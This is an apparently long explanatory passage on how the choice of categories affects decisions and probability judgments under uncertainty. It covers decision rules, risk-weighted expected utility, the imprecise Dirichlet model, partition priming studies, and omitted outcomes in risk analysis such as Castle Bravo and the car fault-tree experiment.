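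Each rule gives up something on that list. Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret all violate strong dominance. Minimax regret can also change its choice between two options when a third is added. Suppose the farmer could sow a third crop that pays 0 in a wet summer and 12 in a dry one. The largest regrets would be 12 for A, 8 for B and 10 for the new crop, so she would switch from A to B even though she does not sow the new crop. Leximin avoids maximin's violation of strong dominance by breaking ties on the second-worst outcome, then the third-worst, and so on, but this makes its advice depend on the number of columns again. The crops (10, 0) and (0, 10) tie, but after the second column is split, (0, 10, 10) beats (10, 0, 0).

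Binmore regards sensitivity to repeated states as fatal to Laplace's rule. Gustafsson answers that this objection would also rule out every plausible rival, because they all have the same defect. He considers a principle that treats two states as distinct only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. But almost any split would pass this test. For example, a bet on the neighbour's car pays differently in the two dry summers, so they would still count as separate states.

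Although Laplace's rule is sensitive to how outcomes are split, Milnor's theorems, which Maskin restates, show that it is the only rule that satisfies the conditions on options and names, a weak form of dominance, and a condition that TU Delft calls bonus invariance, under which adding the same amount to every entry in one column does not change the ranking of the options. Maximin violates bonus invariance. If the government paid the farmer 10 in any dry summer, whatever she had sown, A would pay (10, 10) and B (4, 14), and maximin would switch from B to A. For systems analysis, TU Delft considers the column duplication condition not important at all and favours Laplace's rule. That is reasonable if the analyst has grounds for the categories she uses, but under deep uncertainty she often has none.

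Another response is to keep the middle outcomes and accept that the number of states matters. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) proposes weighting each outcome by its rank, from worst to best. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the act (10, 9, 0) scores 4.7 and (10, 1, 0) scores 2.3, so the first ranks higher, as strong dominance requires. The rule satisfies strong dominance whenever all the weights are above zero. But the weights apply to a fixed number of states, so a chooser who splits a state needs a new set of weights.

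### Risk-weighted expected utility

Rank can also matter to a chooser who does have probabilities. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013), argues that a rational person may care more about what happens in the worse states of an act than in the better ones. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), starts from the worst utility and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For outcomes with utilities u₁ to uₙ, from worst to best:

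REU = u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(P(uₙ)) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

If r(p) = p, REU is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person's r(p) lies below p, and Buchak's usual example is r(p) = p². With that function, an act's REU equals the average utility of the worse of two independent draws from the gamble.

Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, show what lumping does to the theory. Their gamble has utilities of 0, 1 and 2, each with probability 1/3:

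REU = 0 + (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9

Now combine the two lower outcomes. Taken as a gamble of their own, with equal chances of 0 and 1, they have an REU of (1/2)² = 1/4. The coarse gamble therefore gives 1/4 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3:

REU = 1/4 + (1/3)² × (2 − 1/4) = 4/9

Expected utility is 1 in both versions. REU falls because the entry of 1/4 already includes a deduction for risk, and the second calculation deducts for risk again.

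The philosopher Rachael Briggs objected that people who follow REU therefore cannot simplify their decisions as others do. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, replies that they can if they combine outcomes that are adjacent in the ranking. In the gamble above, replacing the two lower outcomes with a single entry of 3/8 restores the total of 5/9, and that entry stays correct if the top prize rises from 2 to 20. Combining the best and worst outcomes works less well because the correct entry depends on the middle outcome. It is 0.5 when the middle outcome is worth 1, but 0.625 when the middle outcome is worth 1.5.

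In Briggs's example, a frozen yogurt may be cursed and may come with a free topping. Every cursed case is worse than every uncursed one, so the buyer can group the cases by the curse but not by the topping. Buchak thinks this matches how sensible people would approach the problem. But the buyer must still know how the fine outcomes rank before she combines them, and under deep uncertainty she may not.

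### Is a safe million dollars safe?

Buchak accepts that REU applies only to final outcomes, whose value does not depend on anything further about the world. This makes REU a theory of the grand world. Thoma and Weisberg argue that requiring final outcomes undermines the theory's best-known supporting example, a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

In one choice, a person chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of nothing, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. In the other, she chooses between a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Most people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. Expected utility forbids this combination, because the difference in expected utility between the riskier and the safer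 option is the same in both choices. REU permits it. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes and r(p) = p², the certain million scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901.

But a million dollars, like the thousand in Savage's example of Jones, is not a final outcome, because the winner's life may still go well or badly. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replaced each prize with a normal distribution of utilities, centred on 0, 1 or 2, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

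| Option | REU with money as the outcome | REU with uncertain lives as outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 1 | 0.887 |
| 1% nothing, 89% $1 million, 10% $5 million | 0.9901 | 0.900 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.02 | −0.073 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.0121 | −0.079 |

The gamble now beats the "certain" million because uncertainty about the rest of life lowers the gamble's value less than it lowers the million's, so the Allais pattern disappears. Two draws from the million both come from the same bell curve, and the worse one averages 0.113 below the centre. Two draws from the gamble sometimes come from different curves, one for $1 million and one for $5 million. The worse draw is then nearly always an ordinary life with a million dollars, worth about 1.

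Thoma and Weisberg tried to recover the pattern by changing the numbers. They replaced p² with other powers of p, from 1 to 10, and found none that worked with a standard deviation of 0.2. As the power rises, the person starts to prefer the 11 per cent chance of $1 million before she starts to prefer the certain million. With a standard deviation of 0.1, powers from 2.05 to almost 2.9 work, but at 0.19 only a narrow range between 2.5 and 2.6 does. Even 0.2 implies more than 99.99997 per cent confidence that life without the million will be worse than the life one would normally expect with it. Someone who uses p² is already so cautious that she would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299. Thoma and Weisberg concede that other risk functions or more realistic distributions might do better.

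Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, offers such a distribution. She argues that a million dollars mainly makes the worst lives less likely, so its curve should be lopsided, with most of the probability near a high value and a long tail towards lower ones. With this change, and a utility of 1.3 instead of 2 for $5 million, p² gives the Allais pattern at a spread of 0.17. However, 0.17 is a scale parameter, and making a normal curve lopsided at a fixed scale reduces its standard deviation, in this case to about 0.106. That is close to the 0.1 that Buchak agrees is implausibly small.

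Her other reply, which doesn't depend on the shape of the curve, is that a thought experiment asks people to set aside complications, so those who answer Allais's question treat the million as valuable in itself. REU captures their reasoning if that is the problem they face, but if they really face the complicated problem, they have misapplied good reasoning. This reply protects the theory as an account of what people find reasonable in an idealised case. It also makes the theory less useful as a guide to actual choices, since even the safest real option has innumerable possible results, as Thoma and Weisberg point out.

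The philosopher Edward McClennen offered a way to keep the small world. In a passage that Thoma and Weisberg quote, he argued that evaluating risks requires "some sort of closure". The chooser decides where to stop describing consequences, and anything beyond that point is irrelevant to her evaluation. On this view, the million is a final outcome if she treats it as one.

Thoma and Weisberg answer that the agent's choices would then depend heavily on how she framed each problem. The interest on a million dollars, or an illness that would prevent her from enjoying it, would not affect her Allais choice but would matter a great deal when she chose a bank or an insurance policy. She could defend a coarse frame as a shortcut for someone with limited time, but then she would do better to maximise ordinary expected utility. Buchak notes that, under plausible assumptions, the two theories recommend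 nearly the same choices in the grand world, and of the two, only expected utility gives the same advice when outcomes are lumped together.

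## How the list of categories shifts the probabilities

Someone who spreads probability evenly over a list of outcomes changes her probabilities whenever she changes the list, as the farmer did when she divided the dry summer into separate outcomes according to her neighbour's car. The list also affects the probabilities that statisticians estimate from data and those that people judge by intuition, though usually less strongly.

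### Equal chances over which categories?

The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the name "principle of indifference" to the rule that alternatives have equal probability if there is no known reason to favour one of them. In *Problems for Probability*, Norton retells Keynes's example of a book whose cover nobody has seen. There is no more reason to expect red than not-red, so the probability of red is 1/2. The same reasoning gives black and blue a probability of 1/2 each, so the three probabilities add up to more than 1.

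Using one list at a time removes the contradiction, but the answer still depends on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot, and someone asks for the chance that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot. If every length is equally likely, the chance is 1/2. But the faces of such a cube have an area of at most 1/4 of a square foot, so if every area is equally likely, the chance is 1/4. Its volume is at most 1/8 of a cubic foot, so if every volume is equally likely, the chance is 1/8.

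The principle can be applied only to the finest partition, but whether this gives the right probabilities depends on how the outcomes came about. Two coins can show no heads, one head or two heads, which suggests 1/3 for each. Splitting "one head" by which coin shows it gives four cases with a probability of 1/4 each, the right answer for two fair tosses. Norton points out that it is right because of what we know about tossing. If the coins are in a collector's display case, one head and one tail is very likely, since the collector will want to show both sides.

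Often there is no finest partition either. Colours, for example, form a continuous spectrum, which physicists can measure by wavelength or by frequency. If equal ranges of wavelength are equally probable, light of 400 to 500 nanometres is as probable as light of 600 to 700. But the first range spans about 150 terahertz and the second about 70, so if equal ranges of frequency are equally probable, the first is more than twice as probable as the second.

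Norton shows that a finite list can cause the same trouble. In one example, someone has picked a square on a diamond-shaped board of 13 squares, in rows of one, three, five, three and one. We have no reason to favour any row or column, so each of the five rows and each of the five columns should have a probability of 1/5. But the top and bottom rows are single squares, both in the middle column, so that column must have a probability of at least 2/5.

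The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to rescue the principle by requiring the same probabilities in any two problems about which we have the same knowledge. Sometimes, but not always, only one distribution meets this requirement. Norton thinks the mistake is using probabilities at all. He accepts that we should treat alternatives alike when we have no reason to distinguish them. So in complete ignorance, "one head" should get the same support as each of the two ways of getting one head. Probabilities cannot express this, because the probability of "one head" must be the sum of the probabilities of those two ways.

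Other critics replace the single probability with a range. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) describes the statistician Peter Walley's 1991 proof of how wide that range must be. Suppose a person assigns probabilities that are consistent with one another, treats all categories alike, and does not let the probabilities depend on how finely she divides the categories. Then she can say only that any event that is neither certain nor impossible has a probability between 0 and 1. This range accurately represents complete ignorance, but from it the farmer could conclude only that crop A is worth something between 0 and 10.

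### Estimating from a few records

Records should reduce the influence of the list, and they do, but slowly. Laplace's rule of succession is that if something has happened on all of N occasions, the probability that it will happen next time is (N + 1)/(N + 2). For a list of k categories, of which one has turned up n times in N observations, the rule becomes:

P(next is of this type) = (n + 1)/(N + k)

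This amounts to adding one imaginary observation of each category to the records. Suppose four of the ten refrigerator breakdowns in a repair shop's records were leaks. If the shop's list has two categories, "leak" and "anything else", the estimated chance that the next breakdown is a leak is 5/12, or 0.42. With five categories it is 5/15, or 0.33, and with ten it is 5/20, or 0.25. A leak detector that pays for itself when that chance is above 0.3 would be worth buying under the first two lists but not the third, even though the records are the same. The length of the list matters much less when there are more records. With 400 leaks in 1,000 breakdowns, the estimate would be 0.400 for two categories and 0.397 for ten.

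Statisticians have proposed other numbers of imaginary observations. Bernard's *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2006) compares the main proposals, and the table applies them to the ten breakdowns.

| Proposal | Imaginary observations per category | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes–Laplace | 1 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Perks | 1/k | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
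| Haldane | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Haldane's proposal is the only one whose probabilities do not depend on the list of categories, because it sets each probability equal to the observed frequency. If the shop has seen one breakdown, and it was a leak, the proposal assigns probability 1 to every future breakdown being a leak.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap put such rules into one formula, (n + s/k)/(N + s), where s is the total number of imaginary observations, shared equally among the categories. Setting s to k gives the rule of succession, and setting it to 1 gives Perks's version. Carnap hoped that logic alone would determine how strongly evidence supports a prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that any particular value of s is arbitrary.

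### Walley's intervals

In 1996 Walley proposed a way to learn from data without letting the list affect the result. His imprecise Dirichlet model keeps a fixed number s of imaginary observations but allows every way of sharing them among the categories. The lowest probability of a leak comes from giving leaks none of them, and the highest from giving leaks all of them:

lower probability = n/(N + s)

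upper probability = (n + s)/(N + s)

The number of categories appears in neither formula. With s = 2, the ten breakdowns give 4/12 to 6/12, or 0.33 to 0.50, whether the list has two categories or ten. Before any breakdowns the interval runs from 0 to 1, and after 400 leaks in 1,000 it runs from 0.399 to 0.401. (A Dirichlet distribution is a standard way to express uncertainty about the shares of several categories. The model starts with all those of strength s, updates each on the data, and reports the lowest and highest results.)

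Walley wanted inferences to satisfy what he called the representation invariance principle. Bernard states it as the requirement that inferences should not depend on refinements or coarsenings of the categories. In Walley's example, someone draws six marbles from a closed bag (blue, green, blue, blue, green and red) and asks for the probability that the next one is red. Nobody knows which colours the bag contains, so any value of k, the number of categories, would be made up. With s = 2, the model gives a probability of red between 1/8 and 3/8.

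The width of the interval still depends on the choice of s. With s = 1, the chance of a leak is 0.36 to 0.45. This interval and the earlier one both lie above 0.3, so the shop should buy the leak detector. If the detector needed a chance of 0.4 to pay for itself, neither interval would settle whether to buy it. Bernard shows that as s approaches 0, the model turns into Haldane's and people learn too quickly, while as s grows without limit, they never learn anything. Walley suggested setting s to 1 or 2, and insisted that it must not depend on the list of categories.

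The statisticians Frank Coolen and Thomas Augustin reject the invariance principle. In *Learning from multinomial data* (2005), they use another of Walley's examples, in which the first three observations are one yellow, one blue and one white, and the question is how probable it is that the next will be red or yellow. With s = 2, Walley's interval for this probability is 0.2 to 0.6, however the observer has grouped the colours. In Coolen and Augustin's method, each colour occupies one segment of a spinning wheel. The three observations divide the wheel into three equal slices, and the next observation is equally likely to fall in any of them. If the observer recorded all three colours, red and yellow might together fill almost the whole wheel, so the interval is 0 to 1. If she recorded blue and white together as "other", the slice between those two observations belongs to "other", so the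 interval narrows to between 0 and 2/3.

Coolen and Augustin argue that someone who has only the lumped records cannot recover the detail, and so has no reason to reach the same conclusion as someone who has it. This is a fair objection to full invariance, because the two people have different evidence. But it does not justify the rule of succession, under which adding categories that nobody had observed lowered the estimate for leaks from 0.42 to 0.25. In Coolen and Augustin's method, as in Walley's, adding such categories changes nothing.

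Walley's model has a more practical weakness when records can contain errors. If the shop never misidentifies a breakdown, one recorded leak refutes the hypothesis that leaks never happen. If the shop could mistake any kind of fault for any other, even very rarely, then four recorded leaks might all be mistakes. The model includes starting distributions arbitrarily close to certainty that leaks never happen, and however many fallible records the shop collects, some of these distributions stay almost as extreme after updating. The interval for the next breakdown therefore stays at 0 to 1. To learn anything, the shop has to exclude some of the extreme starting distributions, which means claiming some knowledge at the outset.

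### How wording changes people's judgments

People who judge probabilities without a formula also lean towards an ignorance prior, which gives every listed category the same starting probability. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed this in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003) by changing only the wording of a question. Asking how likely it is that Sunday "will be hotter than any other day next week" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, so the ignorance prior is 1/2. If the question is instead how likely it is that "the hottest day of the week will be Sunday", it suggests seven possibilities and the prior is 1/7. Participants gave higher probabilities in response to the first wording.

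To rule out the possibility that list-like wording simply makes people give lower numbers, Fox and Rottenstreich also used a weather question whose list-like wording suggested 5/7, which is more than 1/2. This time the average answer was higher with the list-like wording, at 0.72 compared with 0.61 for the other wording. They also found an effect when people had relevant information. Participants read part of a letter recommending a job applicant, and their median estimate of the applicant's chance was 0.40 with the yes-or-no wording and 0.23 with the wording that suggested ten candidates.

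The studies that Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* had small samples, of 42 to 144 people each. For the new study, Ding and Feldman recruited 603 Americans online, gave everyone all the tasks and randomly assigned each person to one wording throughout. In the table, the effect size is the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation of the answers. It is positive if the yes-or-no wording produced the higher mean.

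| Question | Ignorance priors: yes-or-no, list | Mean answers: yes-or-no, list | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 1/2, 1/7 | 32%, 27% | 0.25 |
| Sports | 1/2, 1/7 | 28%, 25% | 0.15 |
| Share prices | 1/2, 1/30 | 20%, 18% | 0.08 |
| Weather, several days together | 1/2, 5/7 | 57%, 67% | −0.48 |
| Job applicant | 1/2, 1/10 | 60%, 48% | 0.40 |

The weather and job questions show clear effects. The evidence for the sports question depends on the statistical test, and the share-price question shows no reliable difference. For the first three questions together, the 2003 data imply an effect size of about 0.55, much larger than any of the new effects.

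The wording also changes people's answers less than one would expect from the ignorance priors, because many people supply the finer list themselves. When the first weather question had yes-or-no wording, 34 per cent of participants answered within five points of 1/7, and only 19 per cent answered within five points of 1/2.

Ding and Feldman found no effect on choices. In 2003, 23 per cent of participants took an uncertain bet when its wording suggested yes or no, against 11 per cent when it suggested a list. In the new study, the figures were 21 per cent for the yes-or-no wording and 24 per cent for the list. Ding and Feldman call their replication mostly successful because three of the four studies gave the expected result. However, they counted the first study on the strength of two questions out of three, a threshold they chose only after collecting the data. FORRT's *Partition Priming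 in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed.

Listing the categories openly, as analysts do when they interview experts, is a more direct test than rewording a question. Fox and the decision analyst Robert Clemen ran five studies of this kind for *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). The first two found that probabilities shifted towards equal shares both for separate events and for continuous quantities that the researchers had cut into ranges. The third and fourth found that the shift was smaller among people who knew more about the subject. In the fifth, leading experts in decision analysis showed it too. Fox and Clemen think that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. They considered three rival explanations, that listed events come to mind more easily, that people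 misread vague categories, and that participants guess what the researcher wants, and concluded that these could not fully account for the results. (Related experiments, in which researchers remove categories from a list, bear on how outcomes come to be left out.)

The list of categories affects people's probability judgments even when they give a range instead of a single number. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, untrained participants gave lower and upper probabilities that depended on the partition. Walley's intervals do not depend on it because of the formula that produces them.

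### What the models predict when a category is split

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory (1994) assumes that each description of an event has a certain amount of support in a person's mind. The probability she reports for a category is its support divided by the total support of all the categories on the list:

reported P(E) = s(E) / (s(E₁) + … + s(Eₖ))

Here s stands for support, not Walley's imaginary observations. The parts of an event may have more combined support than the event described as a whole. Splitting a category therefore either raises its total probability and lowers the others, or leaves them all unchanged. The odds between any two unsplit categories stay the same because their support does not change.

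The economists David Ahn and Haluk Ergin applied this idea to choice in 2010. In their model, partition-dependent expected utility, a person computes her probabilities from support, as above, and then picks the act with the highest expected utility. Suppose the farmer gives "wet" and "dry" a support of 1 each. The probability of a wet summer is then 0.5, and she sows crop A, which has an expected utility of 5, against 4 for crop B. If "dry" is split into two kinds of dry summer with a support of 0.8 each, the probability of a wet summer falls to 1/2.6, or 0.385. The expected utility of crop A falls to 3.85, so she switches to B. Ahn and Ergin identified the conditions a person's choices must meet to fit this model, so an observer can infer support from her choices without asking her for probabilities.

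Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, gives support a specific form. A person has stable underlying beliefs, but she also prefers to stay noncommittal. She reports the probabilities that minimise a weighted sum of two distances, with weight λ on the distance from her beliefs and 1 − λ on the distance from equal shares. If the distance is Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, the solution is:

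reported P(E) = belief(E)^λ / (belief(E₁)^λ + … + belief(Eₖ)^λ)

With λ = 1 she reports what she believes, and with λ = 0 she gives every category the same probability. When λ is above 1, her answers are more extreme than her beliefs.

Suppose a repairer believes that the next breakdown will be a leak with probability 0.5, a motor fault with 0.2 and an electrical fault with 0.3. With λ = 0.7 he reports 0.45, 0.24 and 0.31. If the list splits electrical faults into wiring faults and thermostat faults, which he thinks equally likely, his reports for the two add up to 0.36, while leaks fall to 0.42 and motor faults to 0.22.

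*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (Clemen and Ulu, 2008) uses a weighted average of underlying support and equal shares. With a weight of 0.7 on the repairer's beliefs, it gives almost the same figures as Suleymanov's formula, within one percentage point for every category on both lists. The two formulas differ sharply for very unlikely events. If the belief is one in a thousand and the question offers only "yes" and "no", the weighted average gives 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 15 per cent, while Suleymanov's formula gives 0.8 per cent. Splitting electrical faults also raises the odds of a leak against a motor fault from 1.88 to 1.98 in the weighted average, but leaves them unchanged at 1.90 in Suleymanov's formula, as in support theory.

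Suleymanov tested his formula on data that Benjamin and colleagues published in 2017. They had asked 308 Berkeley students to estimate the probabilities of different numbers of heads in ten tosses of a fair coin, using several lists of categories. A single λ of about 0.69 fits the answers much better than the true probabilities do. (For 104 customers of a food court in Pittsburgh, the best value was 0.23, which gives the categories close to equal probabilities.) But the best value varies with the list. With the categories "0 to 4", "5" and "6 to 10", the students gave each about a third, and the best λ was 0.05. With the categories "0 to 3", "4", "5", "6" and "7 to 10", it was 2.17, because the students overestimated how much more likely five heads was than the other categories.

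These fitted values count against the simpler models. They imply that the students considered four heads 0.86 times as likely as five when all eleven results were listed, but only 0.67 times as likely when the list had five entries. Support theory requires the ratio to be the same for both lists. Suleymanov therefore lets λ vary with the partition, arguing that people may be more confident about some divisions than about others. The extended formula fits well but predicts less. Unless λ is already known for a new list, the formula does not even predict whether splitting a category will raise or lower its total probability.

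### Correcting for the list

Since the list affects the answer, an analyst can ask the same question with several lists. She can worry less if the answers agree, and if they differ, the gap gives her some idea of how large the problem is. Averaging the answers is a weaker remedy. It helps if one list raises a probability and another lowers it, but often all the lists shift it in the same direction. In Ding and Feldman's first weather question, the two wordings produced means of 32 and 27 per cent, both well above the one in seven that is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about next week's weather.

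Rescaling the answers to sum to 1 does not remove the bias either. Suppose the analyst asks the repairer a separate yes-or-no question about each of the three kinds of fault. With λ = 0.7 he answers 0.50 for leaks, 0.27 for motor faults and 0.36 for electrical faults, which sum to 1.13. Dividing each by 1.13 gives 0.44, 0.24 and 0.31. These are still closer to equal shares than his beliefs of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

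If Clemen and Ulu's weighted average is correct, subtraction works better, because every answer to a yes-or-no question includes the same 0.15 from equal shares (0.3 × 0.5), which cancels when one answer is subtracted from another. The repairer would say 0.50 for a leak, 0.64 for "a leak or a motor fault" and 0.71 for "a leak or an electrical fault". Subtracting the first answer from the other two gives 0.14 for a motor fault and 0.21 for an electrical fault, the same 2 to 3 ratio as in his beliefs. For a leak, subtracting his answer for a motor fault alone (0.29) from 0.64 gives 0.35. Dividing the three differences by their sum, 0.70, recovers his beliefs of 0.5 for a leak, 0.2 for a motor fault and 0.3 for an electrical fault. Clemen and Ulu call the underlying property interior additivity. They built a correction method on it and report preliminary evidence that the method reduces partition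 dependence.

Suleymanov's correction also starts from yes-or-no questions. The analyst converts each answer to odds, raises the odds to the power 1/λ and converts them back to probabilities. If she does not know λ, she looks for the value that makes the corrected probabilities add up to 1. For the repairer that value is 0.7, and the corrected probabilities are again 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. For the Berkeley students it was about 0.70. The beliefs Suleymanov recovered this way predicted the students' answers to the other lists better than the true probabilities did. For the list of eleven results, the typical error was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the true probabilities. The correction removes the influence of the list but not other mistakes, and the recovered beliefs still overrated five heads and the most extreme results.

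Both corrections move answers away from equal shares, which is sometimes the wrong direction. With the five-category list, the students' answers were already too extreme, so the usual correction would have made them worse. An analyst therefore needs to know something about the particular people and list, for instance from questions whose answers she can check. Corrections also magnify careless answers. Someone may choose casually between 0.40 and 0.45, but correction widens that difference from 5 percentage points to 7 if λ is 0.7, and to 15 if λ is 0.23, as it was among the food court customers.

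### When equal shares are reasonable

Equal probabilities are reasonable for some lists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a prize behind one of three doors, where a probability of 1/3 for each seems right and worrying about other descriptions seems far-fetched. The doors are separate places where somebody could have put the prize, and they exist regardless of how anyone lists them. The case for equal probabilities is stronger with dice, because manufacturers make them symmetrical and players roll them hard.

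An example from physics shows how the choice of equally likely cases can change a probability. Suppose each of two particles can be in either of two equivalent states. Counting them like two coins gives four equally likely cases, so the particles are in different states half the time. For photons, the right list has three equally likely cases: both in the first state, both in the second, or one in each. They are therefore in different states only a third of the time. The encyclopedia reports that the first way of counting does not apply to any known particles, though it may look more natural, and physicists could not have learned this by thinking about the list alone.

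Equal probabilities are an artefact of the list if its categories were chosen for convenience, such as the headings on a form or round numbers on a scale. The farmer's division of summers into "wet" and "dry" depends on where she drew the line, but she can still find out whether the line matters to her choice. Crop A is better than crop B if the probability of a wet summer is above 0.4. Her two lists gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/3, one above the threshold and one below it, so equal probabilities gave her no good reason to prefer either crop. If crop B paid only 2, the threshold would be 0.2. Crop A would then be better under both lists, and she could sow it without deciding which list was right.

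## How outcomes come to be left out

The farmer could check whether it mattered where she drew the line between wet and dry summers because she had thought of both, but she could not check whether an outcome missing from her list mattered. An analyst may leave out outcomes by overlooking a variable, cutting a variable's range too short, treating connected parts as separate, or using a label so broad that the list looks complete.

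### Variables, ranges, interactions and labels

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) collects cases in which experts overlooked a path to disaster. The insecticide DDT came into widespread use before scientists had considered its side effects. Analysts can also leave out familiar variables that lie outside their own field. An engineer who lists only equipment faults would omit mistakes like those at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where poorly trained operators in a badly designed control room repeatedly misdiagnosed what was wrong with the reactor.

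People tend to leave out outcomes more extreme than any they have experienced. In 1962, Robert Kates found that people living on flood plains treated recent floods as the upper limit of what they could lose. But a short record is a poor guide to that limit. If a flood above two metres has a 1 in 50 chance of happening in any year, there is a 55 per cent chance that thirty years of records contain none. Experts also give ranges that are too narrow. When seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed, each gave a range meant to have an even chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges did.

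A list can include every part of a system and still omit an interaction between them. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems, and a single fire damaged all of them because their control cables ran close together. To illustrate, suppose each system fails one time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail together is 1 in ten billion. If a fire that disables all five has a chance of 1 in 100,000, the true risk is about 100,000 times as high. An analyst who left out the fire could have "all five fail" on the list of outcomes and still judge it too unlikely to matter.

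People can be part of an interaction too. Dams and levees make floods rarer, but they encourage building on the flood plain. According to Slovic and colleagues, the average yearly damage can become larger than before.

A broad label hides outcomes that nobody has thought of, because it already covers them. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. A list with the entry "cargo compartment loses pressure" would have looked complete, even though that entry covered both a flight that could land safely and one that could not.

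### The Castle Bravo test

After a surprise, it is often hard to tell which kind of gap caused it. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the predicted yield as 5 to 6 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), while Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives it as 6 to 7. The actual yield was 15 megatons, the largest of any American nuclear test. Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo* (2013) reports that fallout reached inhabited islands within hours, forced the evacuation of three atolls and exposed about 665 islanders to excessive radiation.

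For decades, the usual explanation was that the designers knew what was in the bomb's fuel but overlooked one of its reactions. The fuel was lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, which absorbs neutrons and produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers had supposedly treated as inert. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 into helium and tritium, leaving a slower neutron that can make more tritium from lithium-6.

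Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, confirm that physicists knew little about this reaction. A reaction's cross section measures how readily it happens. A paper published on the day of the test estimated a cross section of 50 millibarns for one route from lithium-7 to tritium. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate of 325 millibarns for the reaction, close to the modern value of 302. Bates and Chadwick add that physicists should have expected the reaction, because by 1954 they knew enough about how lithium-7 breaks up.

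Yet the gap did not cause the surprise, because modern calculations at Los Alamos show that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. An independent check at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick therefore call the usual explanation false. They suspect other faults in the original calculation, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, but few records survive and the reason may never be fully known.

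The calculation of the yield was therefore the step that left out the outcome. Yield was on the list of variables, but even the higher forecast stopped at 7 megatons, less than half the actual 15, and a fallout plan based on 7 megatons leaves out the fallout from 15. The missing lithium-7 reaction was probably not the fault in the calculation, since adding it would have made the list of reactions more complete but left the forecast nearly as wrong. People found this gap after the surprise and mistook it for the cause.

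### The car that would not start

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published an experiment on whether people notice missing branches. They asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to estimate how many of the delays belonged under each branch of a tree. One group saw the full tree, which had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. Every group's instructions included a warning that the named branches probably did not cover all possibilities.

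The table shows the average answers, in delays per 100. The last row is the sum of the first group's answers for "all other problems" and for the branches that the other groups could not see.

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29 students) | Second pruned tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
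| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| Correct figure for "all other problems" | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

In the first pruned tree, "all other problems" should have risen by 39 points but rose by about 6, so only 16 per cent of what the removed branches had held moved to it. In the second pruned tree, 28 per cent did.

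The students with the first pruned tree answered almost as if the missing causes did not exist. Deleting three rows from the first column and rescaling the rest to total 100 gives 43 for the battery, 32 for fuel, 12 for the engine and 13 for "all other problems", all within two points of their answers. The same calculation fits the second pruned tree less well. It predicts 17 for "all other problems", but the students gave 23. Perhaps more of these students noticed that something was missing from a tree without a battery.

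A second study gave the same result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought starting failures of all kinds were less likely. Leaving out causes can therefore make the failure itself seem rarer, which matters more for a safety decision than how people apportion the failure among its causes.

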